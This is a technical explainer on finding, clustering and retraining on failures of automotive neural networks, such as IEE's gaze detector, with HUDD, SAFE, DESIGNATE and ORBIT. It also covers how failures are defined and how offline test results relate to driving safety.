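# Finding, clustering and retraining on the failures of neural networks in cars, and what safety certification would require

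## Neural networks in cars and the loop of finding, grouping and retraining

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Carmakers and their suppliers use these networks to interpret camera images of the road and of the people inside the car. Every such network fails on some images, and engineers cannot find those images by reading the program because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights.

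One response is a loop of finding images on which the network fails, grouping those that seem to share a cause, and retraining the network on new images that resemble those groups. The best-documented versions come from the University of Luxembourg, whose researchers worked with IEE, a supplier of car sensors. IEE had a practical reason to take part, because its products must comply with safety standards that require engineers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presented HUDD, or Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) followed with SAFE, or Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction, which needs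 no access to the network's internals.

### What a network does with a camera image

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain slant, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, pooling layers shrink them, and units deep in the network respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The final layers compute a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer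 with the highest score.

The Luxembourg group based most of its test cases on AlexNet, a neural network design from 2012. One of AlexNet's inner layers has 256 maps of 169 units each, so it produces more than 43,000 numbers for a single image. None of these numbers is labeled with its meaning.

The weights start roughly random. A training algorithm runs the network on images with known correct answers (the ground truth), measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Engineers then freeze the weights and run the network on a test set of images not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test images with a correct output. Keeping the two sets separate guards against a network that fits its training images closely but does badly on new ones. One of the Luxembourg networks, which classifies head poses, scored 94.45% on its training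 set and 44.07% on a test set showing a face that was not in the training images.

Neural networks in cars estimate whether the driver's eyes are open, where the head points and what occupies each seat. They also recognise traffic signs, detect pedestrians, locate other cars and predict the steering angle. Some of these functions are now compulsory in the EU. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van must have an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and cyclists and a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The Commission's list does not specify how manufacturers must build these functions. Service Public, the French government's information site, describes the distraction warning as a camera behind the steering wheel that triggers an audible alert.

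### A gaze detector with eight directions

The running example is IEE's gaze detector. A camera on the instrument panel photographs the driver. In one design IEE considered, a first network finds landmarks on the face and crops the image to the eyes. Two more networks, one per eye, then sort the gaze into eight directions: top left, top centre, top right, middle left, middle right, bottom left, bottom centre and bottom right. A wrong output can be dangerous because the system may fail to register that the driver is looking away from the road.

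Fahmy and colleagues used images from UnityEyes, a simulator that renders the region around an eye from a three-dimensional model. The gaze angle is one of the simulator's settings, so it gives the correct label without manual labelling. Each gaze direction covers a range of angles, with top centre running from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees. Eyes at 67 and 68 degrees look almost identical but have different labels, so errors are likely near the boundaries. The scheme also has no "middle centre" category, so an eye looking straight ahead must be given one of eight incorrect labels.

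The detector reached 95.95% accuracy on 132,630 test images. Fahmy and colleagues point out that a network could be accurate on average and still be unreliable when the head is turned far to one side, because very few test images show those positions. UnityEyes draws the horizontal angle of the head evenly from 160 degrees (turned right) to 220 degrees (turned left), and one eye is barely visible at either end of that range.

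A high average accuracy can hide complete failure on one kind of image. About a thirtieth of the test images, some 4,400, lie within one degree of either end of the range. A hypothetical network that failed on all of these and nothing else would be 96.7% accurate, better than the real detector, but wrong every time a driver's head was fully turned. The real detector's 5,371 failures would be more than enough to cover all of these images. Accuracy also weighs all errors equally. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bag in a child seat, which may often cause errors in a seat-occupancy network but leads to a false alarm, whereas a misread gaze can hide a real danger.

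Grouping the failures is meant to reveal such pockets. Forty images of turned heads that are easy to miss among 5,371 mixed failures stand out in a folder of their own. However, if the test set contains no turned heads, grouping cannot reveal that the network fails on them.

### The loop, step by step

HUDD and SAFE follow the same outline. People do steps 4, 5 and 7 below, and software does the rest. The figures are for HUDD applied to the gaze detector.

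1. Software runs the trained network on the test set of 132,630 images.
2. It collects the failure-inducing images, meaning those with a wrong output. There were 5,371.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts these into root cause clusters, groups of images that share features thought to explain the failure. HUDD compares activity inside the network, and SAFE compares the appearance of the images. HUDD produced 16 clusters.
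4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and try to name what they have in common, for instance a nearly closed eye. At five images per cluster they would view 80 images, or 1.49% of the failures.
5. Engineers gather new images from the road or from a simulator. This pool, the improvement set, held 72,500 images.
6. Software selects the new images that most resemble the clusters and are therefore likely to make the network fail. This unsafe set held 1,615 images.
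7. Engineers label the unsafe set, which means supplying the correct answer for each image.
8. Software retrains the network on the original training set plus the unsafe set. The old images stay in so that the network does not lose accuracy where it already worked.
9. Software runs the retrained network on the test set again and compares the scores.

Steps 6 and 7 differ most from ordinary practice. Engineers would normally label a whole batch of new images, run the network on it and keep the failures for retraining. HUDD and SAFE predict which images will fail before anyone has labelled them, so people label 1,615 images when they might otherwise have labelled 72,500. It is less clear how many working hours this saves. The simulator supplied the labels for the gaze detector, and *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), a short paper on the software, left a user study of the time savings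 to future work.

The selection in step 6 uses the clusters but not what engineers conclude from them in step 4, so the software would pick the same images if the engineers skipped the inspection. A network's score can therefore improve without anyone understanding why it failed. Engineers need the inspection for the safety analysis, where they describe unsafe situations and decide on countermeasures, such as adding a radar sensor. The inspection can also reveal defects that more images will not fix. For example, the missing "middle centre" direction showed up as its own cluster, and fixing it requires adding an output category. For this reason, Attaoui and colleagues suggest checking the clusters for major defects before starting the automatic retraining.

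### The six networks in the experiments

The HUDD and SAFE papers use the same six networks.

| Task | Source of images | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction (eight classes) | UnityEyes simulator | 61,063 | 132,630 | 95.95% | 5,371 |
| Drowsiness (eyes open or closed) | UnityEyes simulator | 1,704 | 4,232 | 88.03% | 506 |
| Head pose (nine classes) | IEE's simulator | 16,013 | 2,825 | 44.07% | 1,580 |
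| Face landmarks (27 points) | IEE's simulator | 16,013 | 2,825 | 44.99% | 1,554 |
| Eyeglasses (worn or not) | CelebA photographs | 7,916 | 5,276 | 84.12% | 838 |
| Traffic signs | TrafficSigns photographs | 29,416 | 12,631 | 81.65% | 2,317 |

Five of the networks follow AlexNet. The landmark network uses an "hourglass" design, which shrinks the image and then expands it. It outputs positions, so the researchers counted a failure when the points were on average more than four pixels off. They included eyeglass detection mainly to allow a comparison with MODE, an earlier retraining method that had used the same task.

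The two accuracies near 45% need explaining, since nobody would put such a network in a car. IEE's simulator builds images from hand-made face models, which are expensive, and the researchers had six for training and a single different one for testing. The setup imitates a real difficulty, namely that the driver's face was never in the training data, but with very few faces. Networks that start this low have a great deal of room to improve, and the largest gains from retraining come from these two. (The worked example in the SAFE paper gives the head-pose network an accuracy of 88.03%. That is the drowsiness network's figure, and 1,580 failures in 2,825 images fit 44.07%.)

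The failure counts also depend on the training run. When Attaoui and colleagues trained the head-pose network ten times, with a different split of the data each time, the number of failures ranged from 1,371 to 2,089.

The group's 2023 comparison kept the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks and added three others. One classifies rear seats as empty, holding a child or holding an adult (74% accuracy, 884 failures). It uses SVIRO, a set of simulated interiors that IEE generated for ten vehicles. The other two use real road images, one to predict steering angles (84% accuracy, 7,169 failures) and one to locate other cars (91% accuracy, 444 failures).

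### How the networks in cars of 2025 and 2026 differ

These networks are small by present standards (AlexNet has about 60 million weights), and most of them only assign one label to each image. Carmakers have since moved towards "end-to-end" networks, which take in camera images and output a path for the car to follow. *物理AI重塑智驾* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reported that in China, single networks of this type and vision-language-action models, which combine image processing, language and control, went into production cars over 2025 and 2026.

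Alpamayo 2 Super, a model the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in August 2026, has 34 billion weights. It processes views from all around the vehicle and, according to NVIDIA, produces a planned path and a written trace of the reasoning behind it. Developers use it in data centres, rather than in the car, as a teacher for smaller networks. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese account of an industry summit, puts the in-car version at roughly 2 billion weights, which is still about thirty times as many as AlexNet has.

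Size explains only part of the difference, though. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open, camera-only driving network with 68 million weights, barely more than AlexNet. The network outperformed NVIDIA's earlier 10-billion-weight models in simulated driving.

In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) process the driver's whole face with a vision transformer, which relates distant patches of an image directly. Their system estimates a continuous gaze angle and matches it to an object in the road scene. After calibration on each driving sequence, it identified the right object in 79.92% of cases when the driver was looking at something relevant to driving. They argue that convolutional networks cope less well with large head turns because each unit draws on a small part of the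 image. If so, errors on turned heads come partly from the older design, and more training images may only partly fix them. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) raises a different objection, that fixed gaze zones like IEE's do not identify what the driver is looking at.

In principle, the loop works with any network that fails on some inputs, not only AlexNet. But the published experiments all rely on a known correct output for every image, which is much harder to get for a network that plans a path. A path slightly to the left of the one a human driver took may be just as safe. NVIDIA also notes that because a recorded drive is fixed, scoring a planned path against it cannot show how other traffic would have reacted to the car's first move.

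## What counts as a failure-inducing input

Deciding whether an input is failure-inducing requires a correct answer for it and a criterion for how far the network's output may differ from that answer. For a network that picks a class, any output other than the correct class is a failure. When the output is a number or a position, it almost never matches the correct answer exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance, and the number of failures depends on that choice.

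### Choosing the tolerance

The four-pixel limit for the face-landmark network applies to the average error over 27 points. An image would still pass if one point were 100 pixels off and the other 26 were exactly right, because the average error would be 100/27, or about 3.7 pixels.

Attaoui and colleagues took the failure thresholds for their two driving networks from earlier work. In the car-locating task, an image fails if at least one predicted position is more than 10 pixels from the true one. As written, the rule does not cover cars that the network misses altogether, which is arguably the more dangerous error. The steering network fails if its squared error is above 0.18 radian, which the paper gives as 10.3 degrees. Those figures agree only if the error is not squared. An angle whose square is 0.18 is about 24 degrees, so it is unclear whether the 7,169 steering failures were errors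 of more than 10.3 degrees or more than about 24.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested the same steering network, Autumn, with a much tighter limit of 2.5 degrees, averaged over all the images of a drive. Experts considered a drift of up to about one metre from the lane centre safe, and a driver may need 2.7 seconds to react. At 30 km/h a car covers about 22.5 metres in that time, and a one-metre drift over that distance is an angle of about 2.5 degrees. Deriving the limit this way ties it to safety on the road, but also makes it depend heavily on the assumed speed. At 100 km/h the same calculation gives less than one degree.

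### Adversarial, unfamiliar and invalid images

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. It counts as failure-inducing because the correct answer has not changed. But Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, argue that such images matter more for security testing than for ordinary testing, since a working camera is unlikely to produce them. The failures that HUDD clustered came from ordinary test images, not adversarial ones.

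An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the training data, whether or not the network handles it correctly. A network may also fail on images similar to those it was trained on.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently give it a label from the network's domain. An animal classifier doesn't reject invalid inputs the way a square-root program can reject negative numbers, so if it is shown a car, it will still output the name of an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog can look absurd and still plainly show a dog.

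Testing software often treats unfamiliar inputs as invalid. Riccio and Tonella compared two such automatic checks with human judges and found 78% agreement. One image generator drew house numbers in black and white, unlike the training photographs. The judges could read 46 of these images, but both checks rejected all 46. Both checks also accepted four images, from another generator, in which the judges could see no real object.

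### Two awkward eyes

An image of an eye with a gaze angle of 22.6 degrees, just past the 22.5-degree line between two of the gaze detector's classes, counts as a failure if the network picks the neighbouring class. Taken literally, Riccio and Tonella's definition would make this image invalid, because nobody could label it with confidence. The image would pass the looser test used in their experiments, which counted an image as valid if two judges each gave it some class.

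Most of the gaze detector's failures occur at gaze angles near a boundary. Attaoui and colleagues' counts for the eight boundaries add up to 4,766 of the 5,371 failures, or 89%. They count an angle as near a boundary if it is within about 11 degrees, and bands that wide cover half of all gaze angles, so about half of the failures would fall there by chance. Failures are therefore concentrated near the boundaries, but less strongly than the 89% suggests. Many of the failures near boundaries might disappear if failure were defined by the size of the angular error, but that requires a network that outputs an angle, as the system of Cao and colleagues does.

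In the second awkward eye, the eyelid hides the pupil. The simulator still supplies a gaze angle, but the image doesn't show it, so the image is arguably invalid for the gaze detector. The drowsiness network only has to classify the eye as open or closed, which a person might be able to do at a glance, so the same image can be valid for that network.

Attaoui and colleagues class an eye as "unrealistic" if the pupil lies at least 16 pixels beyond the eyelid, and 279 of the drowsiness network's 506 failures are of this kind. If this label is right, more than half of the network's failures come from images that a camera in a car would not record, and retraining on more of them could raise the test score without making the product safer. Fahmy and colleagues recommend improving the simulator when failures stem from its limits. But the label is debatable because a drowsy driver's eyelid does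 cover the pupil, so the product may need to get some of these images right.

### How many generated images people reject

The problem grows when software generates or alters test images. Riccio and Tonella showed 220 people images from five generators. Each image had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. Two people judged each image, and where they agreed, they found 96% of the handwritten digits and about 81% of the house numbers valid. But a valid image can still have the wrong label, because these generators alter an image whose label is known and keep that label for the result. Only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. The rest were labeled incorrectly, so the classifier may have been right about them.

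*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports a similar experiment with newer generators and 364 judges. The share of failure-inducing images that both judges called valid ranged from 23% to 100%, depending on the generator and the kind of picture. In the worst case, 95 generated house numbers had fooled the classifier. Both judges saw a digit in 22 of them, and only 4 of those still showed the intended one. (The other 73 include images on which the judges disagreed, so not all of them were unreadable.)

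*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) studied simulated driving images, which are closer to real roads than digits are. It used diffusion models to change the weather, season or setting, and people then judged whether the road still had the same shape. They agreed on 87 pairs of images and found that the road had changed in 23. That is not a typical rate, because the researchers drew half of the sample from images that an automatic check had already rejected. The road had changed in only 3 of the 51 agreed pairs that had passed the check, so filtering seems to work reasonably well here, although the check also rejected 16 images in which the road had kept its shape.

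*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that adds artificial snow to photographs of power lines. Some of the resulting images are white-outs in which even an expert could not find a fault. Invalid images produce failures that would never occur in use, and they take up testing time, so real weaknesses can go unnoticed. Until someone has checked that the images are valid, a count of generated failures is best read as an upper limit on the number of real ones.

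### From a wrong output to a hazard

A hazard is a potential source of harm to people that arises from how the vehicle behaves. Misreading the driver's gaze can lead to a hazard, but mistaking a bag in the child seat for a child does not. Mistaking a child for an empty seat is far worse, because the seat network is meant to detect unattended children. If the distraction warning treats "top left" and "top centre" alike, confusing them does not affect the warning. Engineers can tell whether a wrong output leads to a hazard only if they know what the rest of the car does with it.

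*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores errors by their consequences. For a phantom object, it calculates how much speed the car would lose by braking for nothing. For a missed object, it calculates how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid it. On two public collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A raw failure count would therefore consist mostly of errors that matter little by this measure. A low count doesn't guarantee safety either. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes another safety score, warns that systems with high conventional scores can still make detection errors that lead to severe accidents.

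### Networks that output a path

An end-to-end driving network doesn't have to label objects, so there may be no wrong label to identify a failure. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the usual substitutes: distance from the path the human driver took, the rate of predicted collisions, and scores from human raters. Distance is the easiest to calculate but also the hardest to defend. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that could merge into the lane on its left or its right. Both paths may be equally far from the recorded one, even though one is safe and the other hits a neighbouring car.

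Another approach needs no correct answers. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) tested a network that labels terrain in images of Mars. One of their checks was whether the network gave consistent outputs for an image and its mirror image. Retraining on images found this way helped as much as retraining on images found with the correct answers. The same check might work for driving, since a mirrored road should usually produce a mirrored path, but it would miss any mistake that the network makes on both versions.

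The remaining option is to let the network drive, normally in a simulator, and record a failure when the car breaks a requirement such as staying on the road. This fits the purpose best, but the failure then applies to a whole drive rather than to a single image. At 20 images per second, a 30-second drive contains 600 images, and it is not obvious which of them a clustering method should treat as failure-inducing.

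### Testing the network alone or in the whole system

Model-level, or offline, testing runs a network on a fixed set of images. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) likens it to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program by itself. System-level, or online, testing puts the network in a simulated or real vehicle, where each output affects the images the camera records next. HUDD and SAFE analyse model-level failures, and Attaoui and colleagues leave system-level testing to future work. How much this gap matters depends on whether offline errors predict unsafe driving.

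Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks both offline and online in the same 90 simulated scenarios. The two tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, nearly always because the offline test accepted a run that failed online. Across the three networks, offline testing accepted 194 runs, and in 150 of those the car went too far from the lane centre. In one scenario, the error on every image was below one degree, but these small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

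Large offline errors predicted online failure much more reliably. Of the 76 runs that failed offline, 74 also failed online, and the other two avoided failure only because the road was short. This result may not apply to HUDD and SAFE, which start from offline failures on single images. The errors here were averaged over a whole drive, and one bad image among hundreds may do no harm.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the cheaper offline test would be enough. No rule predicted agreement between the offline and online tests with more than 71% accuracy. The three networks date from a 2016 competition and drove badly in this simulator, so the exact percentages may not apply to better ones. The cause of the disagreement is more general. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a network that drives must cope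 with the situations it creates, instead of the ones a human driver got into in the recorded data.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this view. Aich and colleagues found an even weaker link between offline and online results than earlier studies had. Giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for different driving networks. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with driving scores in simulation (−0.36), although with seven networks only a very strong correlation would have been significant. A combined offline score for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.90 with driving scores across eight networks.

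The collision part of that score alone reached only 0.45. The network with the best offline collision record came fifth of eight when it had to drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slowness, so a simulated driving score measures more than safety. *iPad* (2025), which presents a driving network of that name, reports that offline collision scores correlated negatively with driving performance across 20 checkpoints saved during training. One suggested reason is that recorded traffic does not react to the car.

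*DriveE2E* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its offline test uses harder and more varied scenes, and the network with the largest path error also drove worst, although the rankings did not fully match. These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 all concern whole networks, so they do not show whether a particular image that fails offline would lead to unsafe driving, which an engineer looking at a cluster of failures needs to know.

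Judging a network one image at a time is less of a problem for cameras that watch the driver. A steering error changes the next road image, but a gaze error doesn't change where the driver looks unless a warning makes the driver look up. Single-image tests would still miss how the warning system combines successive readings. A system that waits for several seconds of averted gaze would ignore one misread image, but it could fail completely if the network misread every image of a driver with a turned head.

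## How failure-inducing inputs are found

Failure-inducing images can come from a labelled test set, from cars on the road, or from a simulator whose settings a search algorithm adjusts until the network fails.

### Labelled test sets

HUDD and SAFE start from a labelled test set. Running the network on the test set takes little compute, but labelling the images can be very expensive. In semantic segmentation, the task in much of the work below, the network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, so a person has to outline every object in every test image. Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 European cities, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images labelled this way.

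A test set covers only what someone photographed, and thousands of images may show only a few situations. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an experimental NASA rover and found that many of the images were nearly identical consecutive frames. In a set like that, one difficult scene can be counted as dozens of failures.

### Recordings from cars on the road

Cars in use meet far more situations than any test set contains, but they cannot keep everything their cameras see. Engineers therefore install triggers, which are conditions under which the car saves a recording. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes three types:

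- A rule-based trigger applies a logical condition to raw signals, such as a threshold that indicates a crash.
- A semantic trigger looks for something a person could name, such as a particular object in the image.
- An error-based trigger fires when behaviour departs from what was expected. In "shadow mode", for example, driving software runs in the background without controlling the car, and the car records moments when the software and the driver disagree.

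*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes how a trigger runs inside the vehicle. A large language model turns an engineer's request into a formal condition. Software in the car checks the condition when relevant new data arrive, up to a set frequency, and starts or flags a recording if the whole condition is true. A hypothetical trigger for the gaze detector is "speed above 50 km/h and more than ten changes of gaze direction in one second", which is faster than people move their eyes.

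A trigger finds only possible failures. The recording has no correct answer attached, and in shadow mode the driver may have been wrong, so someone still has to label the images. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) also lists "one-class classification", in which a model learns from normal driving and flags whatever looks different. This method favours unfamiliar images, which the network may handle well.

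Storage is also limited. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (Feng, Yao and Atkins, 2021) tested a recorder that compresses ordinary video more heavily than unusual video. The recorder raised the memory given to unusual video, relative to ordinary video, by about 25%.

Triggers are least effective at catching failures whose outputs look normal. Suppose the gaze detector outputs "top centre" for every driver whose head is turned far to one side. Its output is steady, so the trigger above never fires. Shadow mode can compare a steering network's output with the driver's own steering, but the car has no second measurement of where the driver is looking.

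### Searching a simulator

A simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand, and it often supplies the correct labels too. Random settings tend to produce many easy images, so a search algorithm uses the network's results on earlier images to choose which settings to try next.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents DESIGNATE, a search method that uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, and combines and alters them to produce new candidates.

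1. **Encode.** Each candidate is a list of simulator settings, here the position and orientation of the car that carries the camera.
2. **Render.** The simulator produces an image and a label map showing what each pixel depicts. (DESIGNATE then makes the image more realistic, as explained below.)
3. **Score the error.** Software runs the network and calculates the overlap between the car pixels it predicted and the true ones: TP / (TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of car pixels the network got right, FP the number it wrongly marked as car, and FN the number it missed. If 400 are right, 100 are wrongly marked and 200 are missed, the overlap is 400/700, or 0.57.
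4. **Score the similarity.** A second network, trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. Software measures the distance *d* between this list and that of the nearest image in an archive of earlier finds. The score is 1/(1 + *d*), or 2 if *d* is below a threshold.
5. **Select.** Low is good on both scores. One candidate "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Candidates that nothing dominates rank first, and ties go to those with the fewest close neighbours.
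6. **Combine and mutate.** New candidates take settings close to those of their parents, with random changes.
7. **Update the archive.** An image that is different enough from everything in the archive goes in. Otherwise it replaces its nearest neighbour there, but only if the network does worse on it.

DESIGNATE repeats this for 100 generations of 12 candidates, or 1,200 images per run.

The following small generation uses invented numbers. The population is A to D, and the distance threshold is 10.

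| Candidate | Position | Heading | Car overlap | Distance to nearest archived image | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | 0° | 0.90 | 15 | 0.063 |
| B | 120 m | 10° | 0.60 | 24 | 0.040 |
| C | 200 m | −20° | 0.30 | 12 | 0.077 |
| D | 300 m | 5° | 0.80 | 9 | 2 |
| E (new) | 130 m | −25° | 0.10 | 20 | 0.048 |
| F (new) | 190 m | 8° | 0.95 | 14 | 0.067 |

B dominates A and D. C has a lower overlap than B but a worse similarity score, so neither dominates the other, and both become parents. E gets a position near B's and a heading near C's, which mutation then turns a few degrees further. F gets the opposite mix. The software pools all six candidates, keeps the best four and drops D and F. Nothing dominates B or E, so they rank first, followed by C and A. The network does much worse on the new view E than on either of its parents.

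A also qualifies for the archive, although the network handled it well, because an image only has to be relevant and different. The archive therefore includes images that are not failures, so someone has to choose a cut-off before clustering it.

The search will also find unrealistic images that score well unless the scoring rules them out. For example, segmentation fails easily when the camera is right up against another car's door, but a real car would rarely be in that position. DESIGNATE therefore gives the worst possible score to images with no cars, images in which cars fill 40% or more of the picture, and positions off the road. The researchers had to map the lanes by hand to enforce the last rule. The search can vary only the settings that someone encoded. DESIGNATE's search moved and turned the camera but never changed the weather.

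### Making simulated images realistic

A network can fail on a simulated image only because the image looks artificial. AirSim, the street simulator in this study, draws something like an American residential area, but the network was trained on European city streets. A network can also do well in simulation and then fail on a real road, if the simulated scene lacks the clutter that would confuse it.

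DESIGNATE deals with this using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. Attaoui and colleagues used Pix2PixHD, a GAN that learns from pairs of label maps and photographs. They trained it on Cityscapes and then gave it AirSim's label maps, so it generated European-looking streets with the simulator's layout. The label map remains the correct answer for the generated image as long as the GAN draws what the map specifies.

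The GAN sometimes leaves out a car. The network was trained on real photographs, so it should do better on the realistic version of a scene than on the simulated one. If the network's overlap is more than 0.1 lower on the realistic version, DESIGNATE discards the image. This rule probably removes some genuine failures too, since the search is meant to find realistic images on which the network does badly. The rule also misses cases where the network fails to detect a car in the simulated image and the GAN then leaves that car out. Such an image would count as a complete failure even though the car is missing from it.

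The GAN was trained on the same photographs as the network under test. The search can therefore produce new arrangements of streets and cars, but their surfaces and lighting will probably resemble those in the photographs.

### What GAN-enhanced search found

Attaoui and colleagues tested two DeepLabV3 networks, one that segments Cityscapes streets and one, from a project with the European Space Agency, that segments Martian terrain. They compared DESIGNATE with random simulator settings (also passed through the GAN) and with three reduced versions of DESIGNATE, one that ignored diversity, one that measured it by comparing pixels, and one that had no GAN. They also compared it with two earlier methods. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs, and DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar scenes where the network gets only one right. They ran every method ten times.

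For retraining, they added up to 900 generated images to the original training set, trained for 100 passes through the data, and tested the result on real photographs. All figures below are medians for the street network.

| Source of images | Car overlap on the generated images (lower is more severe) | Distance between generated images (higher is more diverse) | Car overlap on real photographs after retraining |
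|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | – | 0.82 |
| None (extra training only) | – | – | 0.84 |
| Random settings | 0.85 | 10.99 | 0.85 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 14.97 | 0.90 |
| DESIGNATE, diversity ignored | 0.67 | 12.83 | 0.86 |
| DESIGNATE, pixel comparison | 0.76 | 12.67 | 0.85 |
| DESIGNATE, no GAN | 0.84 | 12.90 | 0.86 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 10.11 | 0.84 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 13.21 | 0.87 |
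| DeepJanus with GAN | 0.87 | 12.11 | 0.86 |

On at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network identified no car pixels correctly. On another quarter, the overlap was 0.91 or more, because the archive's entry rule is loose. The version of DESIGNATE that ignored diversity found somewhat more severe failures, but they were more alike and helped less in retraining. DeepJanus also scored well on severity, but most of its failures involved distant cars only a few pixels wide, which would hardly affect how a car should drive.

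(The diversity figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The study gives an archive threshold of 18, yet the median distance between archived images is 14.97. Replacing an archived image can bring two images closer together than the threshold allows, but that seems unlikely to explain a median below it.)

Extra training alone accounts for 0.02 of the 0.08 improvement in the median overlap. Retraining on DESIGNATE's images also raised the fifth percentile of overlap to 0.34, whereas it was essentially zero for the original network and for every other retraining set. If that result holds up, it matters more for safety than the improvement in the median, because missing a car completely is more dangerous than outlining it imprecisely.

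TACTIC did no better than extra training, even though it had the unfair advantage of making its images by altering photographs from the same validation set that the researchers later used to measure the improvement. Two of its five weather settings, rain and daytime snow, produced pictures with no visible cars, so the generator caused the "failures" there.

The GAN's benefit on the street scenes is less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. It raised DESIGNATE's retraining result from 0.86 to 0.90, but DeepJanus did slightly better without one. The evidence from the Mars experiment is stronger. Its simulator was cruder, and searching without the GAN produced the most severe failures of any method, with a median overlap of 0.32 across the terrain classes, compared with 0.49 for DESIGNATE. Those failures came mostly from the simulator's poor graphics, and retraining on the images gave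 0.46 on real Mars photographs, slightly less than extra training alone (0.47). Retraining on DESIGNATE's images gave 0.53, up from 0.44 for the original network.

Even the successful Mars retraining made the network worse at the top of its range. The upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, although the average improved.

### ORBIT: searching without the correct answer

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that supplies the correct answer, and many do not. PANGU, a leading space simulator, cannot produce terrain labels, and the driving simulators CARLA and AirSim cannot produce slope maps. ORBIT, the method Attaoui and Pastore published in 2025, keeps the genetic algorithm and the similarity score but replaces the error score with one of four substitutes:

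- **Mirroring** compares the network's output for an image with its output for the mirror image.
- **Noise** compares its outputs before and after adding random speckle.
- **Surprise** measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training images.
- **Dropout** switches off random units, runs the network five times and measures how much the outputs vary.

For mirroring and noise, the researchers first gave the network some additional training on mirrored or noisy images. Otherwise the search might only have found that the network was not used to them. (The printed formulas for surprise and dropout have the wrong sign for a search that minimises its scores. They would favour familiar images on which the network is confident. The software presumably reverses them.)

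ORBIT was tested only on the Mars network. Mirroring found the most severe failures, with a median overlap of 0.44 (lower is more severe), compared with 0.50 for DESIGNATE, which used the correct answers. Noise gave 0.48 and surprise 0.50. Dropout gave 0.63, barely better than random settings at 0.64. One likely reason mirroring did best is that when the outputs for an image and its mirror image disagree, at least one must be wrong, whereas an uncertain network may still be right.

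The gains from retraining were modest. The four versions reached medians of 0.49 to 0.50, compared with 0.49 for random images, 0.47 for extra training alone and 0.53 for DESIGNATE. Attaoui and Pastore stress the improvement on the worst images, where the overlap at the fifth percentile rose from 0.01 to about 0.20 with ORBIT and 0.11 with random images. ORBIT added little to extra training alone, which raised the overlap to 0.17.

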